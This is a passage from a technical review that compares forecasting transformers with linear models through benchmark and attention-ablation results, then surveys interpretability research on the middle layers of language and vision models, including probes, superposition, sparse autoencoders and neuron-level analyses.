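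A second test scrambled the order of the readings in the input window. On exchange rates, this raised the linear model's error by 27% on average, while the errors of FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer changed by about 0.1%. A forecaster that does equally well with a scrambled history gains nothing from the order of the readings, so it can't be representing how the series unfolds. On ETTh1, which has clearer cycles, scrambling raised the error by 81% for the linear model, 73% for FEDformer and 57% for Autoformer, but only 2% for Informer.

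In the main comparison, the linear models received 336 past readings and the transformers 96. For hourly data, 96 readings cover four days, so only the linear models could copy the value from the same hour a week earlier. Zeng and colleagues defended the unequal windows by showing that these transformers did no better, and sometimes worse, with longer ones.

"Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?" also argues that scarce training data did not limit the transformers' accuracy. Cutting the traffic training set from about 12,300 hours to 8,760 lowered the errors of FEDformer and Autoformer in seven of eight cases. This is weak evidence about scale, because both training sets are tiny compared with those used for language models.

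### The replies: PatchTST and iTransformer

Nie and colleagues gave PatchTST the same 336 readings as DLinear. To be fair to the older transformers, they also ran three of them with six window lengths each and kept the best results. PatchTST's error was about 20% lower than the best of the older transformers overall. Their results on the traffic data, again 96 hours ahead, separate several of the changes that produced the gain:

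| Model | Past readings | Tokens | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer, all sensors together in each token | 336 | 336 | 0.597 |
| Transformer, each sensor separate, one reading per token | 96 | 96 | 0.518 |
| The same, with a longer window | 336 | 336 | 0.397 |
| DLinear | 336 | none | 0.410 |
| PatchTST | 336 | 42 | 0.367 |
| PatchTST, pretrained to fill in hidden patches | 336 | 42 | 0.349 |

Most of the improvement came from handling each sensor separately and lengthening the window, and neither has much to do with abstraction. A transformer with single readings as tokens was already slightly ahead of DLinear. Patches then lowered the error by 0.030, and pretraining lowered it by another 0.018. Nie and colleagues present the gain from pretraining as evidence that the model learns abstract representations that a linear model cannot. That gain is only modest support for their interpretation,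 because it is about 5%, on one dataset and at one forecast length.

iTransformer, published soon afterwards, uses whole series as tokens, so attention runs between series instead of between moments. It was the top model on five of nine datasets. *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025) points out that merging the four similar ETT datasets into one average raised iTransformer's share of wins from 33.3% to 71.4%.

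The replies may also have succeeded because of their final layers. *Time Series Forecasting Through the Lens of Dynamics* (Brachet, 2026) divides a forecaster into the step that maps past values to future ones and the processing around it. A linear forecaster has only the mapping step. Recent successful transformers process the input window first and then map it to the future, and in Brachet's tests this order did better than the reverse. If this explanation is right, part of PatchTST's success comes from a final layer that closely resembles DLinear.

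### Where the comparison stands

Brigato and colleagues trained more than 3,500 networks to compare DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimeXer (a transformer with attention between patches and between series) on 14 datasets. They searched for good settings for every model on every dataset, with 40 trials per search and windows of 96 to 512 readings, then trained the chosen version three times. The models' average ranks by MSE ranged from 2.93 to 3.21, where 3 is the middle rank. DLinear had the worst average rank, but it beat PatchTST on six of the 14 datasets.

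Small changes to the experimental set-up changed which model ranked first. Averaged over all 14 datasets, iTransformer looked clearly best, with an MSE of 0.57 against 0.80 for DLinear. Almost all of that lead came from one health dataset, MotorImagery, where iTransformer's error was 1.69 and DLinear's was 4.59. Without that dataset, the averages were 0.48 and 0.51. In a separate test on six datasets, TimeXer, DLinear or iTransformer ranked first depending on which of the four usual forecast lengths was left out. Tuning DLinear's settings cut its error on one weather forecast by 15%, more than many of the improvements papers report for new designs.

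The researchers then built a hybrid of PatchTST and iTransformer. It had the best average rank, which is usual for new models in this field. A Friedman test, which checks whether models' ranks across datasets differ more than chance would explain, gave a p-value of 0.95 for the six models. With fourteen datasets, the test has limited power, so the result doesn't prove that the models are equal, but it gives no basis for naming a best one. The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), extended the study to eight models and about 5,000 networks and reached the same conclusion.

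Other papers attribute the conflicting results to the benchmarks. The usual protocol uses a few datasets and four forecast lengths, then averages squared or absolute errors over all windows. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) argues that improving this average has become the field's goal, although it is only a narrow measure of forecast quality. *Unveiling the limitations of transformer models in time series forecasting* notes that reported gains are often marginal and that papers seldom account for variation between training runs. Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025), in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, found that leaving the lookback window length untuned can reverse a ranking. PatchTST performed best with tuned windows, but they attribute its lead largely to the benchmarks, which have simple patterns and only weakly linked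 variables.

Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* that comparing whole architectures hides which design choices produce the differences in performance. A leaderboard doesn't show whether PatchTST beat an older model because of its attention, its patches or its longer window. Removing one component at a time comes closer to showing which of them mattered.

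### Replacing attention

An attention layer does two jobs. It moves information between tokens, and it decides from their content how much to move. In the formula given earlier, the softmax produces a table of weights A, and the output is AV, where V holds the value vectors. Liang and colleagues replaced A with four tables that ignore content:

- With a table of zeros, the attention layer contributes nothing. The residual addition carries each token forward unchanged, and only the feed-forward networks transform it.
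- With an identity table, each token attends only to itself. No information moves between tokens, but the layer keeps its value and output matrices.
- With an average table, every token receives the same equal mixture of all tokens.
- With a fixed table, the model learns one set of weights in training and applies it to every input.

They trained PatchTST with each variant on four ETT datasets and the weather data, at four forecast lengths. Zero attention gave a lower error than ordinary attention in 19 of the 20 combinations, mostly by a few percent, and tied in the other. On the larger electricity and traffic datasets, zero attention did slightly worse, while the average and fixed tables left the error roughly unchanged.

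Liang and colleagues report the same pattern for other models, but not all of their results support it. Their detailed iTransformer results are identical to the PatchTST results, including the standard deviations, so they can't count as separate evidence. Pathformer, a transformer with several patch sizes, behaved much like PatchTST. Lag-Llama, a pretrained forecaster, gave mixed results. With zero attention, its CRPS (an error score for forecast distributions) fell from 0.120 to 0.072 on hospital data but rose from 0.015 to 0.059 on exchange rates.

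The clearest exception is Timer, a pretrained model that generates forecasts patch by patch, much as a language model generates words.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary attention | Average | Identity | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, ETTh1 | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.384 |
| PatchTST, weather | 0.162 | 0.154 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| Timer, weather | 0.166 | 0.172 | 0.174 | 0.171 |
| Timer, electricity | 0.133 | 0.135 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
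| Timer, traffic | 0.350 | 0.358 | 0.397 | 0.394 |

Removing attention raised Timer's error by 16% on electricity and 13% on traffic, while using equal attention weights raised it by only about 2% on each. Timer therefore needs to move information between patches, but it gains very little from using content to select that information.

The replacement experiments test models trained without ordinary attention. Liang and colleagues also disturbed attention in an already trained PatchTST by adding random noise to the attention scores and blending the resulting weights towards a plain average. The forecast barely changed, even when the average completely replaced the learned weights. Similar disturbances to the feed-forward networks raised the error substantially, in line with Yıldırım's zero ablation in a one-layer PatchTST. But the two disturbances aren't equally severe, because changing the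 attention weights leaves the value vectors intact, while noise inside a feed-forward network corrupts the vectors themselves.

Lengthening the patches until a single patch covered the whole window barely changed the error, even though attention then had no other tokens to compare. Adding transformer blocks to PatchTST and iTransformer did not significantly improve accuracy and sometimes caused overfitting. Freezing PatchTST's embedding at its random initial values changed the error by at most 0.001 on seven datasets.

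The frozen embedding is weak evidence for Liang and colleagues' view that linear embeddings are ineffective. When a random matrix turns 16 readings into 128 numbers, all 16 can almost certainly be recovered, and later layers can learn to work with whatever mixture it produces.

### What remains when attention is gone

PatchTST without attention is still a capable forecaster because its last layer maps all 42 patch vectors to the forecast with one large matrix. With vectors of 128 numbers and a forecast of 96 steps, that matrix has 516,096 weights, eight times as many as the whole of DLinear. If attention contributes nothing, the forecast is

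$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_{p=1}^{42} H_p\, g(x_p, p)$$

where x_p is the pth patch, g is the nonlinear function that the feed-forward networks compute, H_p is the part of the final matrix that handles that position, and b is a constant. Apart from a rescaling of the whole window, the model adds up separate contributions from each patch. It can react nonlinearly to what happens inside a patch, but it can't make the effect of one patch depend on the content of another.

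Every patch can therefore still reach the forecast in this experiment, so it can't show that a forecaster doesn't need to combine patches. It does show that, on these benchmarks, adding up separate contributions from the patches works about as well as letting the patches interact. This still counts against the idea of layered representations, because a hierarchy needs interactions. With the single-button heater, for example, a sum of separate contributions can't determine whether the number of presses is odd or even if the presses fall in different patches.

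Timer's results fit this account. If Timer predicts the next patch from the vector of the latest one, as language models do with words, then zeroing attention removes its access to most of the history, and replacing attention with an average restores that access.

An earlier study by Guo and others found that removing attention did make forecasts worse across several models and datasets. Liang and colleagues attribute the different results to model size, since removing the layer also removes its parameters, whereas using an identity or average table keeps most of them. But PatchTST did just as well with zero attention, which also removes those parameters. The results more likely differ because the studies used different datasets and models.

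Attention might also fail because it is hard to train, even if it would be useful once trained well. Ilbert (2024) argues in *SAMformer* that attention draws training towards sharp minima, solutions whose error rises steeply with any small change to the weights, and that these generalize badly. SAMformer uses a training method that avoids sharp minima. This improved its forecasts, and the model matched Moirai with far fewer parameters. Attention still made little difference when Liang and colleagues ran their replacements on SAMformer. Across five datasets, the error with zero attention was between 1% lower and 2% higher than with ordinary attention.

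Most of the models in these experiments are small, and so are their training sets. The ETT data, for example, track only seven variables for each piece of equipment over two years. *Revealing Scaling Paradox in Large-scale Time Series Models* (2026) partly addresses this limitation by removing layers from eight large forecasting models, some adapted from language models, with 90 million to 6 billion parameters. Keeping fewer than 30% of the layers improved accuracy in over 95% of tasks. If each layer built a necessary level of description on the one before, removing most of them should severely reduce accuracy. The result doesn't show what the remaining layers represent, and it doesn't rule out a hierarchy that spans only a few layers.

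### The same tests on a vision transformer

PatchTST has almost the same architecture as ViT, so Liang and colleagues ran parallel tests on an image classifier. They trained an eight-block ViT from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it classified 89.8% of the test images correctly.

Liang and colleagues first set the position vectors in both trained models to zero. ViT's accuracy fell to 32.4%, while PatchTST's error stayed at 0.142. In ViT, neighbouring positions had similar position vectors, but in PatchTST the similarity was unrelated to distance. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to PatchTST's last layer, which has separate weights for each position and so doesn't need the patches' vectors to encode their order. The result is therefore better evidence about the output layer than about what the other layers learned.

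The second test replaced the attention weights in some of ViT's blocks with plain averages.

| Blocks with averaged attention | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | |
| 1 and 2 | 88.8% | −1.0 |
| 3 and 4 | 84.4% | −5.4 |
| 5 and 6 | 73.2% | −16.6 |
| 7 and 8 | 75.0% | −14.8 |
| 1 to 4 | 82.1% | −7.7 |
| 5 to 8 | 44.2% | −45.6 |
| All eight | 33.4% | −56.4 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that ViT's early blocks mainly build a representation of each patch through their feed-forward networks, and that attention becomes important once those representations are meaningful enough to compare. Averaging blocks 5 to 8 together lowered performance by 45.6 points, while the drops from averaging each of the two pairs separately added up to 31.4, so the later blocks can partly make up for one another. The layered account predicts this pattern for images. Adding blocks to PatchTST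 and iTransformer produced no comparable change.

The comparison is evidence that the two models differ, but it doesn't show that the data alone caused the difference. A vision transformer normally classifies an image from a single summary vector, which gets information from the patches only through the layers, whereas PatchTST's output layer reads every patch directly. The tasks also differ, since naming the object in a photograph requires combining its parts, while a forecast of tomorrow's temperature can depend heavily on today's. Testing a forecaster with a single summary vector, or an image model with a separate output weight for each patch, would better separate the effect of the data from that of the output layer. Both models were also trained on little data, and this ViT is far smaller than the ones in common use.

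### A series with hidden states

Benchmark data may need no interaction between patches, in which case a model has no reason to learn any. Liang and colleagues therefore made an artificial series in which attention should help. It has three components:

1. A sine wave with a height of 1 repeats every 100 steps.
2. A triangular pulse, 10 steps wide, occurs every 80 steps. Its height is half the value of a hidden state.
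3. Random noise has a standard deviation of 0.025.

The hidden state follows a state machine, a set of rules in which the current state determines either the next state or the probabilities of the possible next states. In this machine, the move from state 0 to state 1 is random, but state 2 always arrives at a predictable point. The hidden state has the same role as a hidden symbol in a grammar.

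The researchers trained PatchTST to predict 96 steps from 336, split into 21 patches. Four or five of these patches contained an event. An ideal model would attend mostly to the latest one or two events, work out the current state, and use the rules to predict the height of the next pulse.

PatchTST did not learn to do this. In all three of its blocks, patches with events received almost the same range of attention weights as patches without them. Versions with 16 heads and with one head performed nearly alike, and most of the 16 heads spread their attention almost evenly. In one example, the latest event had a value of 0 and the rules required 2 next, but the model predicted 1. The patch containing that event received almost no attention. A pulse's height is half the state's value, so a value of 0 produces no visible pulse. The model therefore had to detect that an expected pulse was missing,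 which is harder than recognizing a tall one.

Across 51,200 samples, the model predicted the random transition poorly, which was unavoidable because the transition is random. It usually predicted state 2 correctly but did worse on state 3, which has the value 2. For state 3, it often predicted a value near 1, and sometimes about 1.75. When the next value is uncertain, squared error favors a forecast between the possible values, so a forecast of 1.75 suggests that the model had learned some of the pattern without identifying the state.

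The training loss strongly penalized errors in the pulses' heights. If the model predicts a value of 1 instead of 2, the pulse's peak is 0.5 too low. The squared error then averages about 0.083 over the pulse and about 0.010 over the whole 80-step cycle, or about 17 times the variance of the noise.

This experiment is the most direct evidence in the study that a forecasting transformer can fail to form a useful intermediate representation when one exists. Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to the embedding, which they think gives attention no meaningful features to compare, but their data don't establish this. Changing the embedding to a small network or a residual block did not remove the problem on weather data, where averaged attention still did as well as ordinary attention. Transformers trained on Garnier-Brun and colleagues' artificial grammar did recover hidden symbols, but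 they read discrete tokens and predicted discrete symbols. PatchTST read mixtures of a wave, a pulse and noise, and had to predict 96 numbers at once, so the tokens, the output layer or the training objective might each be responsible. The PatchTST experiment also covers only one architecture and one set of rules.

### When attention across variables helps

Many datasets contain several related series, such as temperature and humidity, so attention can also compare variables. Chen and colleagues investigated why attention within a series and attention across series give similar results, and why transformers with point-wise tokens (one moment in time per token) usually do worse than other transformers. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and tested models on synthetic data. On common benchmarks, links between variables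 contributed only slightly to accuracy.

This helps explain the weakness of point-wise tokens. In models such as Informer, each token combines the values of all the variables at one moment. If accuracy comes mainly from each series' own past, then for predicting any one series, such a token contains one useful reading mixed with many that don't help. A patch or whole-series token contains many consecutive readings from the same series. The traffic results are consistent with this, since a transformer with single readings as tokens did well once each sensor had its own tokens.

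Chen and colleagues also found that two simple components were crucial, Z-score normalization and the skip connection (another name for the residual addition). Z-score normalization subtracts the mean of each window and divides by its standard deviation, so the model doesn't have to handle shifts in level. Neither component involves learning abstract features. The researchers also attribute these findings largely to the nature of the benchmarks, and they checked their conclusions on healthcare data.

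Data with stronger links between variables can favour transformers. In *Statistical benchmarking of transformer models in low signal-to-noise time-series forecasting*, Garcia and Remy (2026) generated series from known rules and added heavy noise, roughly as in financial data. Each dataset had ten series with 20 features each, 2,500 time steps for training (about ten years of daily data) and 1,500 for testing. Their four-block transformer alternated attention over time with attention across series. They scored each model by the correlation between its forecasts and the best possible forecasts, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

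The table compares it with Lasso, a linear regression that sets most of its weights to zero. The signal strength is the correlation between the best possible forecast and the actual outcome. At 0.1, even the best possible forecast would explain only 1% of the variance.

| What drives the target | Lasso, signal 0.1 | Transformer, signal 0.1 | Lasso, signal 0.5 | Transformer, signal 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
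| A weighted sum of today's features | 0.785 | 0.212 | 0.995 | 0.693 |
| The same, one day earlier | 0.812 | 0.181 | 0.996 | 0.734 |
| Features of other series | 0.099 | 0.118 | 0.435 | 0.589 |
| One feature, with its sign set by another | about 0 | 0.124 | about 0 | 0.493 |

Lasso was easily the best model on linear effects, as expected. Only the transformer detected the last effect, in which one feature is multiplied by the sign of another. Boosting (a method that adds up many small decision trees) and a plain feed-forward network can represent that rule but didn't find it. They received all 2,000 inputs (20 features for each of ten series on each of ten days) as one list and had to find the relevant pair among them. The transformer applied the same feed-forward network to every series on every day, so each combination of series and day gave it another example of the rule. Its advantage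 came from reusing weights, much as the convolutional networks' advantage did on artificial grammars. Both features belong to the same token, so the rule doesn't require attention.

A model needs a way to combine information across series to capture the effect of one series on another, and the transformer usually led in tests of these effects. Its lead was partly due to Garcia and Remy's Lasso using one set of weights for all ten target series, although each series in this test followed a different rule. A linear model with separate weights for each series could represent the effect exactly. Even with shared weights, Lasso beat the transformer at a signal strength of 0.2, by 0.288 to 0.218.

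When Garcia and Remy combined all the effects in one target, Lasso again had the highest overall correlation because it captured the linear parts well, but the transformer picked up a wider range of effects. Forcing the transformer's attention weights to be sparse during training raised its correlation with the best forecast by up to 10% to 20%, and the benefit was clearest when the signal was weakest.

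The transformer did very poorly on a test that its design should have suited, in which each target depended on yesterday's features of other series. One block could have fetched yesterday's values and the next could have passed them across series, which is the simplest case of one layer building on another. The plain feed-forward network, which has no built-in structure for time or series, did best. Garcia and Remy left the explanation for later work.

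## What the middle layers of language and vision models hold

Replacing a forecaster's attention layers shows how much its predictions depend on them, but not what the layers contain. Researchers have looked inside language and vision models much more closely. The idea that those models succeed by building up abstraction combines three claims:

1. A probe can read abstract properties, such as a word's grammatical role, from the middle layers.
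2. The model uses those properties to produce its output.
3. The model needed several layers to compute them.

Most of the evidence concerns which properties probes can decode from the middle layers. Evidence that models use these properties is newer, and few studies directly test whether depth was necessary.

### From parts of speech to pronouns

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used probes to find where BERT holds different kinds of information about a sentence. In "Maria told Anna that she had won", one probe might label "told" as a verb, while others might group "she had won" as a clause, recognise "Maria" as a name, identify who did the telling, or decide whom "she" refers to. The regions of the network responsible for these tasks appeared in that order. Older language software ran the same steps one after another.

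The order held only on average. Within a single sentence, BERT often revised an early interpretation once later layers had computed more of the meaning. In *Does BERT rediscover a classical NLP pipeline?* (2022), Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the evidence and objected that it doesn't support such a tidy division between layers.

The tasks also differ in how much text they require. Neighbouring words are often enough to identify a word's part of speech, but a pronoun may refer to a name several clauses earlier. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) found that the apparent order of the tasks can change with the length of context in the test examples. Pronoun resolution may therefore appear in later layers partly because the name can be far from the pronoun, not only because the task is more abstract.

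For images, the expected hierarchy runs from edges to parts to whole objects. A convolutional network has some of this order built in, because each early filter covers a small area and only later layers can take in the whole picture. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that a vision transformer's representations were more uniform from layer to layer than a convolutional network's, because attention let early layers gather information from the whole image and residual connections carried features from low layers to high ones. A vision transformer can therefore match a convolutional network without such clearly separated stages.

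### Why the last layer is often not the best

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the vectors from each layer of language models on 32 tasks, including classifying and grouping texts. In nearly every task, some middle layer beat the last one, which suggests that not every layer adds useful abstraction. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network. The pattern also appeared in Mamba, which processes text with a running state instead of attention, so it isn't specific to transformers.

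To explain it, Skean and colleagues measured how widely a text's token vectors spread over different directions:

$$S=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here p_i is the square of the ith singular value of the matrix of token vectors, divided by the sum of all the squares. If a text has four tokens with identical vectors, S is 0 because the vectors all point in the same direction. If the four vectors are equally long and perpendicular to one another, S is ln 4, or about 1.39. In Pythia, a family of language models trained to predict the next token, S dropped sharply in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues suggest that these layers discard noise and keep what matters. The middle layers also changed most during training, while the earliest layers settled quickly.

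This compression can't be the whole explanation. S stayed high throughout BERT, which reads the whole sentence at once, and varied little across Mamba's layers. Yet in both models, the middle layers outperformed the last layer.

Skean and colleagues also tested five vision transformers on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. Accuracy rose through the last layer in four of them but peaked in the middle layers of the fifth, AIM. AIM predicts an image's next patch from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts words. They concluded that the training objective matters more than whether the data are text or images.

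Later results complicate that conclusion. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained vision models to match pictures with their captions, without next-patch prediction. The best features for detecting objects, estimating depth and answering questions about documents were in different middle layers, and these features rivalled those of models designed for such tasks. Bolya and colleagues had to train the model further to bring the features to its output.

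ImageNet may have been too similar to the models' training data to show the effect. Odonnat and colleagues probed 15 vision models on 18 datasets, and the table gives results for the versions with 307 million parameters. Each cell shows the accuracy of a probe on the last layer's output, followed by the gain from probing the best place in the network instead.

| Model | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Sketches | Quick line drawings (Quickdraw) |
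|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 94.9% (+1.2) | 45.1% (+7.3) | 43.5% (+4.1) |
| DINOv2 | 99.0% (+0.1) | 73.9% (+2.8) | 59.6% (+8.4) |
| DINOv3 | 98.8% (+0.1) | 77.4% (+1.4) | 61.0% (+7.0) |
| AIMv2 | 98.1% (+0.3) | 79.4% (+1.0) | 60.7% (+6.9) |

The gains were larger on datasets harder for the models. When the researchers trained a probe on clean photographs and tested it on corrupted ones, the best layer moved earlier as the corruption got worse. Training the whole model on the new data removed the advantage of the middle layers, and accuracy then rose steadily towards the last layer. The last layers seem to specialise in the training task, while earlier ones keep features that transfer more widely. Odonnat and colleagues caution that the models differ in too many ways to identify a cause.

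Depth mattered less than these gains suggest, because they also come from choosing where to read inside a layer. The best place was most often inside the last layer's feed-forward network, rather than at the layer's output. In nine language models, reading the ordinary layer output at 60% depth instead of at the end improved accuracy by only about 0.5 percentage points on average. Reading the rescaled vectors that enter the feed-forward network at the same depth improved it by 2.4 points.

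Both studies support the claim that high-level properties are readable in the middle layers, but not that the model uses them.

### Superposition

Probes test for properties that the researcher chose in advance. Finding what else a layer holds is harder, because a vector of 768 numbers may represent more than 768 features (properties such as a topic). In that case, called superposition, each feature would correspond to a direction, and the directions would overlap.

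Suppose a layer's vectors have only two numbers and the layer must record whether a text mentions music, money or weather. The three directions could be 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 1 | 0 |
| Money | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Weather | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A feature's reading is the dot product of the layer's vector with that feature's direction, with negative results replaced by zero. A text about money alone has the vector (−0.5, 0.87), which gives the correct readings of 0 for music, 1 for money and 0 for weather. A text that mentions both music and money has the sum of their vectors, (0.5, 0.87). The readings are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features appear at half strength. If a text mentions all three, the vectors cancel to (0, 0), so the layer records none of them.

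The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If three features each appear independently in 5% of texts, about 95% of the texts with any of them have exactly one. If each appears in half of all texts, that share falls to 43%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two conditions for the scheme, that features are sparse and that the model can tolerate some interference. Rare features are natural candidates for sharing directions, while common or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

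Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how Anthropic researchers studied this by training a very small model that had to remember 400 features with only 30 neurons. Toy models like this one show that superposition can happen, but not how common it is in a large trained model. A neuron is one of the numbers inside a feed-forward network. The usual evidence for superposition is that many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. For example, the first number in the table above is positive for music and negative for both money and weather.

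But polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Two features could have the perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) across two neurons. Each neuron would then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists such rotation, redundancy from training noise, and limited capacity as competing explanations, and notes that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

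### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing by rewriting each vector as a short list of features from a large dictionary. One version, described in *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), takes a layer's vector x and computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

The matrix W_enc scores every feature in the dictionary, which has more features than x has numbers. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, and b is a learned offset. Training minimizes the reconstruction error:

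$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$$

Another common version replaces the fixed k with a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations, λΣ|z_i|, so that using more features increases the loss.

With the three directions above and k = 1, the autoencoder can rebuild the money vector exactly, but for music and money together its squared error is at least 0.75. A larger dictionary could remove this error by adding a fourth direction for the combination. The features that a sparse autoencoder finds therefore depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose as well as on the model.

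Researchers first trained sparse autoencoders on small language models and found features that were mostly easier to interpret than single neurons. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that in larger models, researchers found abstract features that worked across languages and did not depend on particular words. Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When the researchers set this feature far above its normal level, the model described itself as the bridge.

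Heap, Lawson and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders also produce interpretable-looking features when trained on transformers with random weights. The structure might have been in the text already and survived the random layers, or the random layers might have created it. Some features from trained models clearly came from learned computation, but the usual summary scores often couldn't identify them. A list of interpretable features is therefore weak evidence of learned abstraction without a comparison against a random network. It doesn't prove superposition either, because dictionary methods can recover interpretable features without superposition, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

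Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to decompose whole models into such components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the main reason is the need for research that can help with AI safety sooner.

### Whether single neurons are already readable

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread this evidence. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that first suggested superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review's coverage, the neuron responded to a V shape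 that cat faces and car fronts share.

Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata also trained versions that varied in size by a factor of 300. The small versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. If a shortage of space caused unrelated concepts to share neurons, the small versions should have mixed them, but they didn't.

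In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Many neurons that seemed to mix jobs had gradually extended one. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The estimates depend on which weak activations to count and on what qualifies as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* also reports that, in response, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of a leading model's internals that anyone understands below 0.01%.

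In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that runs only some of its feed-forward neurons on each token. Its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of single neurons also predicted whether those neurons would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy when the comparison passages were random text. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts.

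The sparsity result came from a single model, so inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, and in the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so researchers have far more to interpret.

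In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a token's vector as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model responded to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and added the word "John" both times. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

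This last result counts against the idea that each layer describes the text in its own code. The layers may instead add concepts to a shared code. The rest of the dispute, over the best units for studying a model, matters less here because researchers find abstract concepts whether they study neurons or learned features.

### Whether the model uses what researchers can read

The Golden Gate Bridge experiment shows that a feature can affect a model's output, but setting the feature abnormally high may have effects that never occur in normal use. The same caution applies to single neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that adding a neuron's output vector steers a model about as well as trained methods do.

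Stronger evidence comes from changing an intermediate step and checking whether the answer changes to match. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, such as from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step, and steering them changed the output. In a separate test, about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject.

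Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines such intermediate steps with a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a layer's vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For layer ℓ, the researchers computed the average effect of a small change in that layer's vector on the final layer's vectors:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

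Here h is a token's vector, and the average covers 1,000 prompts and every pair of positions with t′ ≥ t. Multiplying a layer's vector by J_ℓ and then by the model's output matrix gives a score for every word in the vocabulary.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the top-scoring words were mostly noise. In the middle layers, they were abstract words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, these words included "halfway" and "done". In the final layers, the words were closer to the next token. The early noise may come partly from the tool, because a single averaged matrix approximates nearly the whole network in those layers. The tool also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

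The researchers then edited the vectors, for instance by swapping the strengths of two concepts in a vector and leaving the rest unchanged. If a model represents "France" before naming its capital, swapping "France" with "Italy" should lead it to answer "Rome". Anthropic reports that these patterns affect the model's performance on reasoning tasks, and that the model can use one concept for many purposes, such as recalling France's capital, currency or continent.

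When the researchers suppressed the patterns, the model still wrote fluent, grammatical text and recalled simple facts, but lost much of its ability to reason in several steps. So language models use some abstract representations in their middle layers, but much of their ordinary language ability doesn't depend on the ones this tool finds. Grammar may rely on other representations, such as the neurons for verb agreement.

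The evidence that models use the properties held in their middle layers is weaker for vision. Liang and colleagues' image classifier lost most accuracy when they averaged attention in its later blocks, but that doesn't show which properties those blocks had computed.

### Whether the layers were necessary

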